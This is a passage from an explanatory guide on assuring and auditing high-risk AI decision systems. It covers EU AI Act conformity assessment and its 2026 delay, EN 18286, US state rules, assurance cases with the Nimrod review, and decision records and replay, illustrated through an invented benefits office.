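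Under Article 17, the provider also needs a quality management system, with written procedures for design, testing, data, suppliers, system changes, incident reports and staff responsibilities. A small firm's system can be simpler, as long as it gives the same level of protection.

For benefits and hiring systems, the provider does the conformity assessment itself, under a procedure the Act calls internal control. It verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, checks its documentation against the requirements, and confirms that development and monitoring match that documentation. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity, attaches the CE marking, and registers the system in an EU database. A public authority that finds a listed system missing from the database may not use it, so the invented office would have to check.

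After the sale, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and review evidence of how the system performs in use. If the system no longer conforms, the provider must fix, withdraw, disable or recall it. A deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Providers must also report serious incidents, which include deaths, injuries and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a wave of discriminatory payment stops could qualify.

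### Who assesses which system, and from when

Some high-risk systems need a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has designated to carry out assessments under the Act.

| Type of system | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics, such as hiring, credit, education and benefits | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, such as remote face recognition | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications and chooses internal control | 2 December 2027 |
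| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

For biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, the national regulator that enforces the AI Act (the market surveillance authority) replaces the notified body. Adding AI to a regulated product does not by itself require an outside assessor. If a product law lets manufacturers assess their own products when they follow harmonised standards, they can still do so, but only if they also follow standards or specifications that cover the AI Act's requirements. A notified body's certificate lasts up to four years for a listed use and up to five for a product.

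The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, set these dates. They replaced the original dates of 2 August 2026 for listed uses and 2 August 2027 for products. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first original deadline.

Systems already in use have longer to comply. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a system before the duties apply, it can keep selling the same type and model until it significantly changes the design. A company could therefore launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and avoid the assessment for as long as it made no significant design changes. This gives vendors a reason to launch early and put off improvements. For systems intended for public authorities, the Act as adopted in 2024 set a final deadline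 of 2 August 2030.

### What EN 18286 covers

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Following the standard is voluntary, and an authority can still rebut the presumption by proving a breach.

The first such standard for the AI Act is EN 18286:2026, on quality management. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect, following citation, to 14 October. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control throughout a system's life, in any sector.

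In CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft released for public comment, "quality" means compliance with the regulations rather than customer satisfaction. A benefits office might be delighted with a model that catches many mistaken claims, but the model's quality would be poor in this sense if the vendor had never examined it for bias.

The draft of EN 18286 lists the legal provisions that the standard is meant to cover: nearly all of Article 17(1), the basic duty to prepare technical documentation in Article 11, and monitoring after sale in Article 72. It does not cover the substance of risk management, data governance, human oversight or accuracy. CEN-CENELEC planned separate standards for those, and another on bias. Following EN 18286 therefore gives a vendor no presumption that its training data meet the legal requirements.

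The scope of the presumption is less clear than the draft's list suggests. Article 40(1) grants it for the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and the European Commission's request for the standards describes it as covering Articles 9 to 15. Article 17 is in Section 3, and Article 72 is in another chapter. Article 40(2), as amended in 2026, mentions a presumption for Section 3, but in a passage about what standards the Commission should request. Read strictly, Article 40(1) supports the presumption for only one article on the list, Article 11. The standard's purpose plainly suggests that the presumption should cover Article 17 too, and an authority would find it awkward to reject a quality system that follows a standard the EU itself has cited. A cautious provider should still keep evidence that it meets Article 17 directly.

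ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. Adam Leon Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the EU's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the international standard did not fully match the Act, so the standards bodies wrote a European one. One obstacle was that ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation select controls from a list, and a harmonised standard may not leave such choices to the provider. The draft European standard, EN 18286, also has a clause on suppliers, changes, monitoring after sale and serious incidents, and its comparison table shows no corresponding clause in ISO/IEC 42001.

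A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can reuse much of what it already has in place, such as staff roles, internal audits and management reviews. It would need to add the procedures specific to the Act and apply them to each high-risk product.

### When a change requires a new assessment

A provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the system stays with the same deployer. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

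At the invented office, letting the score stop payments automatically would be a substantial modification if the vendor had assessed the model as an aid to caseworkers, but correcting a spelling mistake on their screen would not. Lowering the threshold so that the model flags 9,000 claims instead of 6,000 is harder to classify. The model and its purpose stay the same, but caseworkers would have a third less time per flagged claim, which could undermine the human oversight that the vendor relied on in its assessment. The vendor can avoid a dispute over such changes by stating in advance the range of thresholds it has assessed.

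If the office makes a substantial modification itself, it becomes the provider under Article 25 and takes on all the provider's duties. The vendor must then hand over documentation, explain known weaknesses and give the office access for testing. The same applies if the office uses a general-purpose chatbot to score claims, except that the chatbot's maker need not help if it clearly ruled out high-risk uses. A public agency could acquire these duties without realising it when a member of staff finds a new use for a tool.

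Changes to a system that continues to learn after sale do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The draft of EN 18286 suggests documenting the expected changes in performance, how to tell versions apart, the test data and numerical limits for accepting an update, and the combined effect of all updates.

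Small updates can add up to a large change that is easy to overlook. Suppose the vendor retrains the benefits model every month and accepts an update if no district's flag rate rises by more than 5% of the previous month's rate. A district that starts with 10% of its claims flagged could have 18% flagged after a year (10 × 1.05¹² ≈ 18), even though every update passed. Also comparing each version with the one last assessed would catch this.

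Frequent updates cause two further problems. A provider often can't tell whether an unplanned change has affected compliance without repeating many of the original tests, so deciding whether to reassess can take nearly as much work as reassessing. A vendor that builds on another company's language model also may not know when that model changes. The draft standard requires providers to review unintended changes as well as planned ones, which in practice means running a fixed set of tests regularly, even when nobody believes anything has changed.

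The provider is the first to decide whether a modification is substantial, and a new assessment takes time and money. An auditor should therefore ask for the list of changes that the provider decided were not substantial, with the test results behind each decision.

### Arguments over self-assessment

The practical case for internal control is that Europe may not have enough notified bodies to examine every hiring tool and credit model. When the EU postponed the rules, it acknowledged that national arrangements for conformity assessment were already late. Self-assessment could be temporary, because the Act allows the Commission to extend outside assessment to other listed uses after considering how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

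An outside assessor who examines a product only before sale would also miss a good deal, because much depends on the deployer's staff, deadlines and appeals, which the vendor doesn't control.

But the provider has an interest in the result. It chooses the metrics, sets the pass marks, judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and declares that its product conforms. Under the accountants' rules this would not count as assurance, because the practitioner cannot be the responsible party. Authorities can demand the documentation and act against a false declaration, but only if they check. People can judge their own projects too leniently. Managers at the US Small Business Administration, for example, thought their fraud model was not high-impact until the inspector general disagreed.

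The Act's dividing line is also hard to justify by harm alone. Someone whose benefit is wrongly stopped can lose their home, which is at least as serious as the harm from many errors in biometric identification.

Internal control is still worth having, mainly because it requires the provider to write down its tests and reasons at the time. An independent auditor can later check those records, which makes the audit cheaper. Until the records have been checked, a claimant has little reason to rely on the declaration. A public body buying a high-risk system could require an outside examination in the contract, because the Act does not prevent it from asking for more than the legal minimum.

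### Arguments over the 2026 delay

The European Union gave two main reasons for the delay: the standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. The dates support the first reason, because providers had no harmonised standard to follow in August 2026, when the duties for listed uses were originally due to start. The first standard took effect ten weeks later. Without standards, each provider would have had to interpret the Act's broad terms alone, and two careful firms might have built quite different controls.

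Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments are "more cosmetic than real". On this view, the delay postpones the burden on providers until December 2027 but does little to reduce it.

People affected by these systems have the opposite complaint. For another 16 months, a provider can sell a hiring or benefits system without the assessment, and the exemption for existing designs extends the gap. The standards may explain why providers couldn't yet claim a presumption of conformity, but a company doesn't need a standard to test its model for errors or document its training data.

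A shorter delay, or an early duty to document and register systems, would have protected people better while the standards were being finished. The new dates are at least fixed, so providers can plan. But the original problem could recur if the standards on data, risk and accuracy are not ready by the end of 2027. If the Act's conditions are met, the Commission could then issue common specifications, which create a presumption of conformity as standards do.

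### Colorado and California

Colorado once planned an approach closer to the EU's. Its 2024 law, Senate Bill 24-205, would have required companies that use AI in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters to run a risk management programme and assess the system's impact every year. The law named ISO/IEC 42001 as one acceptable basis for the programme, which would have given the standard a legal role it lacks under the EU Act.

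The state postponed the law from February to June 2026 and then, in May, replaced it with Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The replacement drops the compulsory programme and the impact assessments. Companies must instead tell people that they use automated technology in such decisions, explain adverse results, and offer a way to correct wrong data and obtain human review. Developers must give documentation to the companies that use their systems.

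California still requires businesses to assess the risks of using automated technology for significant decisions, including hiring and lending, under privacy law regulations in force since January 2026. Businesses already using the technology have until the end of 2027 to complete the assessment. An executive must then attest to it in a filing with the state's privacy agency, and the first filings are due in April 2028. From January 2027, businesses must also notify people before using the technology, explain its logic on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

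These California rules apply only where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business falls outside them if a reviewer knows how to interpret the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. The rules cover businesses, not government, so a Californian version of the invented benefits office would be exempt.

Separate civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, apply California's employment discrimination law to automated hiring tools and require employers to keep the related data for four years. The regulations do not require bias testing, but a court can consider whether an employer tested for bias and how well, which gives careful employers a practical reason to commission a test.

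When a company buys a scoring tool to screen job applicants, the three jurisdictions differ on who must assess it. In the EU, the vendor will have to assess the tool before selling it. In California, the employer assesses its own use of the tool, and an executive vouches for the assessment. In Colorado, nobody has to assess the tool in advance, and much depends on rejected applicants asking for a review. None of these laws requires an independent audit of the tool. California does require some businesses to have independent cybersecurity audits, so an employer there might need an auditor to check how it protects applicants' data. That audit would not cover how the employer uses the data to reject applicants.

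## Assurance cases: arguing from evidence that a system is acceptable

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a particular use. In an assurance case, the invented benefits office would write down, step by step, why it is acceptable to investigate 6,000 people a year because of a score, so that other people can look for mistakes in the argument. The office might hold a certificate for its vendor's management system, a declaration that the model conforms to the EU AI Act, and its own records of appeals, but none of these contains that explanation.

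### Origins in safety engineering

Engineers call an assurance case about safety a "safety case". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. In the 1970s, a British committee on workplace safety gave other industries a reason to adopt it. The committee found that detailed rules encouraged firms to comply without thinking and were often out of date by the time they took effect, according to the NASA report *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016). Britain therefore made operators assess their own risks, choose controls and show that the controls were adequate. The approach later spread to oil platforms, railways, military equipment, cars and some American medical devices.

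A checklist records whether an organisation has done certain things. The benefits office could truthfully tick "tested the model for accuracy" even if it had tested an old version on claims from another region. In an assurance case, the office would have to explain why the results of that test should apply to the current model and the office's own claimants, which would make the weakness much harder to miss. Checklists are quicker to complete and easier to compare, though, so a full assurance case is probably not worth writing for software that transcribes meetings.

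### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "At least 40% of flagged benefit claims contain a serious mistake." (This section calls a request for money a "benefit claim" where the two meanings of "claim" could be confused.) The context specifies what the statement covers, including the model version, the threshold and the people affected. Evidence includes test results, logs and interviews. The argument is the reasoning from the evidence to a claim, or from several smaller claims to a larger one.

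A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) distinguishes defeaters that undercut a claim from those that rebut it. If the office discovers that its accuracy test used last year's model, that undercuts the claim that the current model is accurate. The current model may still be accurate, but the test is no longer a good reason to think so. A new test in which most flags turn out to be mistaken would rebut the claim.

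Many engineers draw their assurance cases as trees in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The reference for GSN is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard (Version 3)* (2021), from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC). The main claim, or "goal", sits in a rectangle at the top. Below it, a parallelogram holds the "strategy", which is the reasoning that divides the goal into smaller goals, and circles at the bottom hold the evidence. Rounded boxes to the side give the context, and ovals give assumptions and justifications. Arrows mean either "supported by" or "in context of". A critic can add a "counter goal" that challenges any element, and if the challenge succeeds, the editor marks that element as defeated. Another notation, Claims–Arguments–Evidence, uses plainer names for much the same tree.

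### A case for the invented benefits office

The top claim is "Using the model to choose which benefit claims caseworkers investigate is acceptable at this office." The context specifies the current model, a threshold that flags one benefit claim in ten, and a rule that payments continue until a caseworker decides. "Acceptable" is too vague for reviewers to apply consistently, so the office divides the top claim into five sub-claims and sets any numerical limits before it sees the results.

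| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Accuracy: at least 40% of flagged benefit claims contain a mistake that justifies stopping payment | Caseworkers stopped payment on 50% of them |
| Unequal burden: no group is investigated and then cleared at more than 1.5 times the average rate | Rates by age, sex, disability and district |
| Disagreement: caseworkers can reject a flag, and do so when it is wrong | They rejected 3,000 flags, and in a trial they caught 18 of 20 deliberately false ones |
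| Appeals: people who win an appeal get their money back within 30 days | Dates of every successful appeal and repayment |
| Monitoring: the office notices a breach of any limit within a month and corrects it | Monthly figures, and a record of how staff handled an earlier breach |

The vendor's certificate would not directly support any of these claims, but it could support a narrower one, such as that the vendor reviews changes to the model before releasing them.

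The tree also needs a claim that the five sub-claims cover everything important. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a side claim and want separate evidence for it. The office could ask caseworkers and welfare advisers what else might go wrong. Suppose an adviser points out that a flag stays on a claimant's record and raises next year's score, even when the caseworker found nothing wrong. People could then face repeated investigations for no good reason even if all five sub-claims were true. The office would have to add a sixth sub-claim or delete the old flags.

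### Two defeaters and what would answer them

An auditor objects that caseworkers saw the model's score before deciding. The 50% stop rate may therefore partly measure their trust in the model, which undercuts the accuracy sub-claim.

To answer this, the office could take a random sample of 300 flagged benefit claims, mix them with unflagged ones, and have experienced caseworkers review them without seeing the scores or the earlier decisions. If they would stop payment on 138 of the 300 flagged claims (46%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 52%), the sub-claim just holds, but it fails if they would stop only 90 (30%).

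Even at the better result of 46%, the office would have stopped 2,760 payments instead of 3,000, so some people may have lost money because of the score. The director would have to accept that risk in writing or reduce it, perhaps by hiding the score until the caseworker has read the file.

The other defeater comes from welfare advisers, who say that the model flags too many people who apply in a second language. The office had not calculated rates by language. It now finds that caseworkers investigated and cleared 756 of the 6,000 claimants who applied in a second language, or 12.6%, compared with 3,000 of all 60,000 claimants, or 5%. The ratio is about 2.5, above the limit of 1.5, so this evidence rebuts the sub-claim on unequal burden.

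The office could change something, such as the application form or one of the model's inputs, and then show on new benefit claims that the ratio had fallen below 1.5. Or it could stop using the model for this group and narrow the context accordingly. Until it does one of these, the top claim lacks adequate support, even if the office can explain why the model behaves this way.

### Assurance 2.0, AMLAS and ethical assurance

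People can diagram a bad argument in GSN as neatly as a good one. Bloomfield and Rushby designed Assurance 2.0 to make the reasoning stricter. In an ordinary case, the sub-claims may only suggest that the claim above them is true. In Assurance 2.0, the sub-claims and side claim at each step should guarantee that claim if they are true, and any step that falls short needs special attention. Reviewers accept the case only when they have dealt with every doubt they know of and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Minor doubts can stay if someone has examined and knowingly accepted them.

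The method also asks whether evidence can distinguish a true claim from a false one. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss compares how likely the evidence is in each case:

(P(evidence if true) − P(evidence if false)) ÷ (P(evidence if true) + P(evidence if false))

Ticked "reviewed" boxes would be weak evidence that caseworkers read every flagged file if 99% of files were ticked when caseworkers read them and 97% when they didn't. The measure would be only 0.01. The trial with 20 false flags would give much stronger evidence if careful caseworkers had an 80% chance of catching at least 18 and careless ones had a 10% chance. The measure would then be 0.78. Bloomfield and Rushby usually recommend judging these likelihoods as low, medium or high instead of inventing exact figures. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which tried Assurance 2.0 on an argument about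 AI-assisted cyberattacks, notes that practitioners still have to decide how much evidence is enough.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) deals specifically with machine-learning components. Its process, developed at the University of York, has six stages: scoping, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and a template for the part of the argument that uses it. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the process to an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, and counts 34 items of evidence in a complete set.

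AMLAS would suit the benefits office's accuracy sub-claim because it requires developers to show that their data match the conditions in which the model will be used. It would help much less with appeals. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) points out that AMLAS's safety requirements always concern the model's performance and robustness, and that AMLAS covers only models that learn from labelled examples before deployment.

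Researchers at the UK's Alan Turing Institute extended assurance cases to ethical goals. In *Fair by design*, Kaas, Burr and colleagues (2024) make fairness the top-level goal and apply the method to a tool that helps clinicians predict high blood pressure in patients with type 2 diabetes. They argue that a single fairness statistic is not enough, partly because developers can satisfy it artificially. A company whose hiring model undervalues women could add a rule that selects one woman for every man, which would equalise the numbers without correcting the model. The case should therefore also cover earlier choices, such as what to predict and whom to consult, and effects on other people, including the clinicians.

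Ethical claims are harder to settle than most safety claims. Nearly everyone agrees that a plane should not crash, but people who agree on all the facts about the benefits office may still disagree about whether it is fair. An assurance case requires the office to state which idea of fairness it chose and why, so claimants can object to the choice itself, but it can't resolve the disagreement.

### Applications to decision systems in 2025 and 2026

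Researchers, mostly from Australia's national science agency CSIRO, wrote a safety case for a pilot system that evaluates bids for government contracts (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*). Two people normally score each bid independently, but in the pilot OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one of them. Nobody knows the correct score for a bid, so the researchers argued that the new process was at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one.

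Lee and colleagues tested pairs of human reviewers and pairs that included an AI reviewer on 200 synthetic bids. The human pairs were inconsistent 3.0% of the time and the pairs with an AI 2.8%, both below the preset limit of 5%. The researchers conclude that the office can safely adopt the AI reviewer.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. If the percentages are shares of bids, the difference between the two arrangements is less than one bid in 200. The paper also treats the 5% limit both as a ceiling on inconsistency and as the largest acceptable increase over human reviewers. If it is the largest acceptable increase, the AI arrangement could have been inconsistent 8% of the time and still passed. More importantly, agreement is weak evidence of fairness, because a human and an AI that both favoured polished bids from large companies would agree closely. The case is still useful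 because its claims and numbers are explicit enough for an outsider to find these problems.

Most other recent work has less to do with decisions about people. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) uses the Turing Institute's method to argue that an AI-based simulation of British airspace is accurate enough for its purpose. *E-LENS* (2025) proposes building ethical cases from users' requirements. An organisation that tried this on a benefits system would need to count claimants as users, because caseworkers' requirements could be quite different from theirs.

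### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel reached a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. Contractors and officials had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official 2009 review, concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the crash.

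The RAF's Nimrod had been flying for 30 years when work on its safety case began. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the review's finding that the people involved widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway", so the £400,000 project became a paperwork exercise. According to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, which reproduces the review's summary, the manufacturer BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Haddon-Cave's *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) adds that nobody at the aircraft's home base had helped to write the case and very few people there knew it existed.

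Organisations that write assurance cases for AI face the same temptation, because many of their systems are already in use. If the benefits office's model has run for three years without a scandal, its managers may look only for evidence that confirms their decision to use it. Haddon-Cave advised against reconstructing the case that engineers should have written when they designed a system. For an older system, an organisation should look for hazards, argue that "the risks are controlled" rather than that "the system is safe", and identify what still needs fixing.

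Feakins and colleagues make a related criticism of safety cases for the most advanced AI models. Developers often argue that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing dangerous. Aircraft engineers test their engines but also rely on design decisions that made failure less likely. Feakins and colleagues want the safety argument to begin before development and continue until the system is retired.

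Despite the failings of the Nimrod safety case, Haddon-Cave called safety cases invaluable and recommended keeping them. He wanted them to be short, written in-house with front-line staff, and renamed "risk cases". Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases. The new name might have helped, but involving the people who flew and maintained the aircraft would probably have helped much more.

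### Confirmation bias and independent challenge

Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that people who set out to argue that a system is acceptable tend to read ambiguous evidence in its favour. Outside reviewers are a good defence, but they usually arrive after the authors have committed to a conclusion. Assurance 2.0 therefore requires the authors to record defeaters from the start. They can also write a countercase, which argues for the opposite of the top claim. At the benefits office, a separate team arguing that the model should not choose whom to investigate could well have found the language problem before the welfare advisers did.

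Finding defeaters depends heavily on reviewers' imagination. Gohar and Hunter (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, found that the search lacks a standard structure, and sorted real examples into seven broad categories that reviewers can work through. These categories are good prompts, but reviewers who treat them as a complete checklist may miss defeaters that don't fit.

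An independent review can still fail. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* quotes the finding that QinetiQ shared responsibility for the failure. Haddon-Cave also cites a British rail inquiry in which a former inspector complained that auditors chased paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. An auditor of the benefits office should therefore redo some of the work, such as by drawing a fresh sample of flagged files, and should ask caseworkers whether the assurance case describes what they do.

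Lee and colleagues propose that the developer build the case, a government body or accredited third party check it, and a registry keep each approved version for later auditors. This division satisfies the accountants' rule that the responsible party can't be the practitioner. Slides from the assurance firm NCC Group (2024) suggest that the evaluator finish with a short written judgement of whether the system is adequate, beginning "On the basis of this case". Having to write this judgement makes it harder for the evaluator to approve a case without reading it.

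Language models could do part of the review, and *LLMs as Judges* (2025) explores this for cases written in GSN. They can quickly find claims without evidence or steps that don't follow. But a model that sees only the document can't discover that the evidence is false or that caseworkers ignore the procedure, so it would also need access to the underlying records.

### Giving an argument a number

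Some researchers want to calculate how confident a reader should be in the top claim. Words alone can mislead. For example, officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion disagreed about what a "fair chance" of success meant. But confidence is hard to calculate correctly.

Suppose reviewers are 95% confident in each of the benefits office's five sub-claims. If the sub-claims are independent, multiplying gives 77% confidence that all five are true. A more cautious rule adds the five 5% doubts and subtracts the total from 100%, which gives at least 75%. Both figures fall as a more detailed case adds sub-claims. With 20 sub-claims at 95%, multiplying gives 36%.

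Averaging avoids this but can hide a failure. If confidence in the sub-claim on unequal burden drops to 10%, the average is still 78%, slightly higher than the figure multiplication gave when all five sub-claims were strong.

Graydon and Holloway examined 12 published techniques and found implausible results for nine. Of the other three, two had no worked example they could reproduce and one had an unsuitable example. In one test, the argument covered 21 hazards. When they made the evidence about a single hazard strongly negative, the calculated support for safety fell only from 0.80 to 0.77. They then combined 19 of the other hazards into one entry, without changing the system, and the figure dropped to 0.08.

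Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, reply that reviewers should calculate confidence only after they have checked the logic and resolved the defeaters. The sub-claim with 10% confidence would then have stopped the review before anyone took an average. They no longer recommend their earlier rules, multiplying and adding doubts, for general use. They now choose a rule according to how the sub-claims are related. For example, two different tests for the same fault can justify more confidence together than either does alone.

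This answers most of the counterexamples, but largely because people have already rejected the bad arguments. The inputs are still personal estimates. Graydon and Holloway suggested checking whether different analysts reach similar figures, whether equally good versions of a case score alike, and whether systems with low scores have more accidents. Until the new method passes such tests, its numbers are better for deciding where to gather more evidence than whether to use a system. The benefits office would inform claimants better by publishing its unresolved defeaters than by announcing 87% confidence.

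### Updating the case

An assurance case goes out of date when the system or its surroundings change. Lee and colleagues suggest a standard argument for each update, whose top claim is that the system remains acceptably safe. The organisation shows that it followed its procedure for changes, that the new version performs no worse than the old one, and that its monitoring figures are within limits it set beforehand. To catch a gradual decline, the office should also compare each version with the one reviewers last approved.

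Monitoring data can then provide defeaters. If the benefits office's monthly figures show that repayments after successful appeals now take 45 days, above the 30-day limit, staff should mark the appeals sub-claim as defeated, along with the top claim that depends on it. A named manager would then have to fix the delay, restrict the use of the model, or suspend it. Raising the limit to 50 days would make the case look sound again without shortening the delay, so any change to a limit needs the same independent review as a change to the model.

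Keeping a case current this way takes a lot of work. Lee and colleagues warn that monitoring can produce more evidence than people can check, so a small office could start by linking each sub-claim to one figure and one responsible person.

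## Building a system so that its decisions can be audited

An auditor can test an assurance case only if the relevant records exist. If the invented benefits office claims that it repays people within 30 days of a successful appeal, the auditor needs recorded dates to check the claim. A system is auditable if a competent outsider can establish what it did, why, and under whose authority. This is difficult to add later because ordinary use destroys much of the evidence: addresses in registers change, vendors replace models, and staff edit letter templates. The office therefore has to decide what to save before the system makes its first decision.

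### Questions about one stopped payment

The easiest way to decide what to record about each decision is to imagine an auditor investigating one stopped payment. The auditor will want to know what the claimant submitted, what other data the system consulted, and which model and threshold it used. The auditor will also ask what the caseworker saw on the screen, what the caseworker did and why, what the office told the claimant, and whether the claimant appealed and with what result. Each answer needs a field in the decision record, which is the stored data from which an auditor can reconstruct one decision.

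The record below is invented. In this example, the benefits office also uses a language model, hosted by an outside company, to summarise each flagged claimant's file for the caseworker.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Case number | 41,207 |
| Input as received | Claim form of 3 March and the claimant's letter of 10 March, saved as unaltered files |
| Data sources | Payroll register, copy of 1 March: income of €1,490 a month, against €1,140 on the form |
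| Versions | Scoring model 4.2; threshold of 0.70, which the head of operations approved on 12 January; summary prompt 9; dated identifier of the language model |
| Output | Score of 0.81, so the system flagged the claim; full text of the summary |
| Explanation shown | "Payroll income exceeds declared income" |
| Reviewer | Caseworker 117, authorised to stop payments, had the file open for 11 minutes on 12 March |
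| Action and reason | Stopped payment: "Undeclared income" |
| Notice sent | Letter of 12 March, giving the reason and the right to appeal |
| Appeal and outcome | Appeal of 19 March succeeded on 9 April because the payroll entry belonged to someone with the same name; office repaid the claimant on 21 April |

With this record, an auditor can trace the mistake to the step that matched the claimant with the payroll register. The model scored the data it received as its designers intended, so retraining it wouldn't help the next person with a common name. If the office had saved only the score and the outcome of the appeal, the auditor might well have blamed the model.

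The record also raises doubts about the review. In the letter of 10 March, the claimant wrote that they had never worked for the employer listed in the payroll register. The summary left this out, and the caseworker's reason is almost the same as the explanation on the screen. The auditor would want to know whether the caseworker read the letter. An organisation chart that includes human oversight would not help to answer that. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the evidence for oversight includes a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

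Staff should add later events, such as the appeal, as new entries instead of overwriting old ones. The office also needs records for the 54,000 claims that the model did not flag, though these can be shorter. Without them, nobody could look for mistaken claims that the model missed or check whether it applied the same threshold to flagged and unflagged claimants.

### Replaying a decision

Replay means running a recorded decision again with the recorded inputs and versions, to see whether the same output results. For case 41,207, it would work like this:

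1. The auditor selects the case, so that the office can't offer only those it knows will work, and retrieves the record.
2. Engineers load scoring model 4.2, the code that prepares its inputs, and the original software libraries on an isolated computer. A replay on the live system could send the claimant another letter.
3. They feed in the saved form and the payroll figure from the copy of 1 March, not from today's register.
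4. They compare the new score with the recorded 0.81 and apply the recorded threshold.
5. If the results differ, they swap one component at a time, such as the payroll copy or a library, until they find the cause.

Scores may differ in the last decimal places because computers round numbers slightly differently. The auditor should therefore set a tolerance in advance, perhaps 0.0001, and separately check scores close to the threshold, where a tiny difference could change who gets flagged.

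Engineers can also replay a decision with one input changed. If they replace the wrong payroll figure with the claimant's real income and the score falls from 0.81 to 0.46, the wrong figure caused the flag.

A successful replay shows that the record accurately describes what the software did, but not that the decision was right, since case 41,207 would also replay perfectly. Nobody can replay the caseworker's judgment, so the caseworker's reason has to be recorded at the time. The share of sampled decisions that replay correctly can still serve as a governance metric.

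### What prevents an exact replay

Changed data are the most common obstacle to replaying a decision. If the record contains only a link to the payroll register, the replay will use whatever the register holds today. The office can save the values it used, or keep dated copies of the whole register if thousands of decisions use the same values.

Models also change, sometimes without notice. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Piernot and Jankov, 2026) notes that companies update or replace the models they host, so a system tested in spring may behave differently in autumn. A customer can often request a specific dated version, but the vendor will eventually retire it. After that, the saved results of the fixed set of tests that providers run to detect unplanned changes still show how the old version behaved.

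Language models usually generate text by drawing each piece at random from a set of likely candidates. Even with this randomness turned off, the same request can produce different answers. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent a model the same request 1,000 times with the randomness off and got 80 different answers. Servers process requests from many customers together, and the size of the group affects the order in which the computer adds numbers. Because the computer rounds as it adds, a different order can give a slightly different sum, which occasionally changes which word the model picks. The researchers rewrote the calculations so that group size no longer mattered and got 1,000 identical answers, though more slowly. The office could ask a vendor for this but could not impose it on a model that it reaches over the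 internet.

Many systems also retrieve documents and give them to the model along with the question. If the office's language model uses the benefits manual, the summary could change if the manual is amended or the search ranks pages differently. The record should therefore contain the passages the model received, not just a link to the manual.

A tool call is a request from a model to other software, for example to look up an address. The same call may return a different answer next month, and some calls trigger actions, such as booking an interview. When replaying a decision, engineers should supply the saved response instead of making the call again.

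Designers can limit all these problems by leaving as little as possible to the language model. *PerceptFence* (2026), a program that filters what an AI assistant can see of a shared screen, uses only fixed rules, so the same test input and settings always produce the same result. The benefits office could similarly put the threshold, deadlines and eligibility rules in ordinary code, so that only the summary would be hard to replay.

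### What to store when exact replay is impossible

For the summary, the office should save the language model's full input and output: the prompt (including any instructions the caseworker can't see), the retrieved passages, every tool call with its response, and the complete answer. It should also save the settings, the time, and the model identifier that the vendor returned. An auditor can then read exactly what the caseworker read, even if no one can generate it again.

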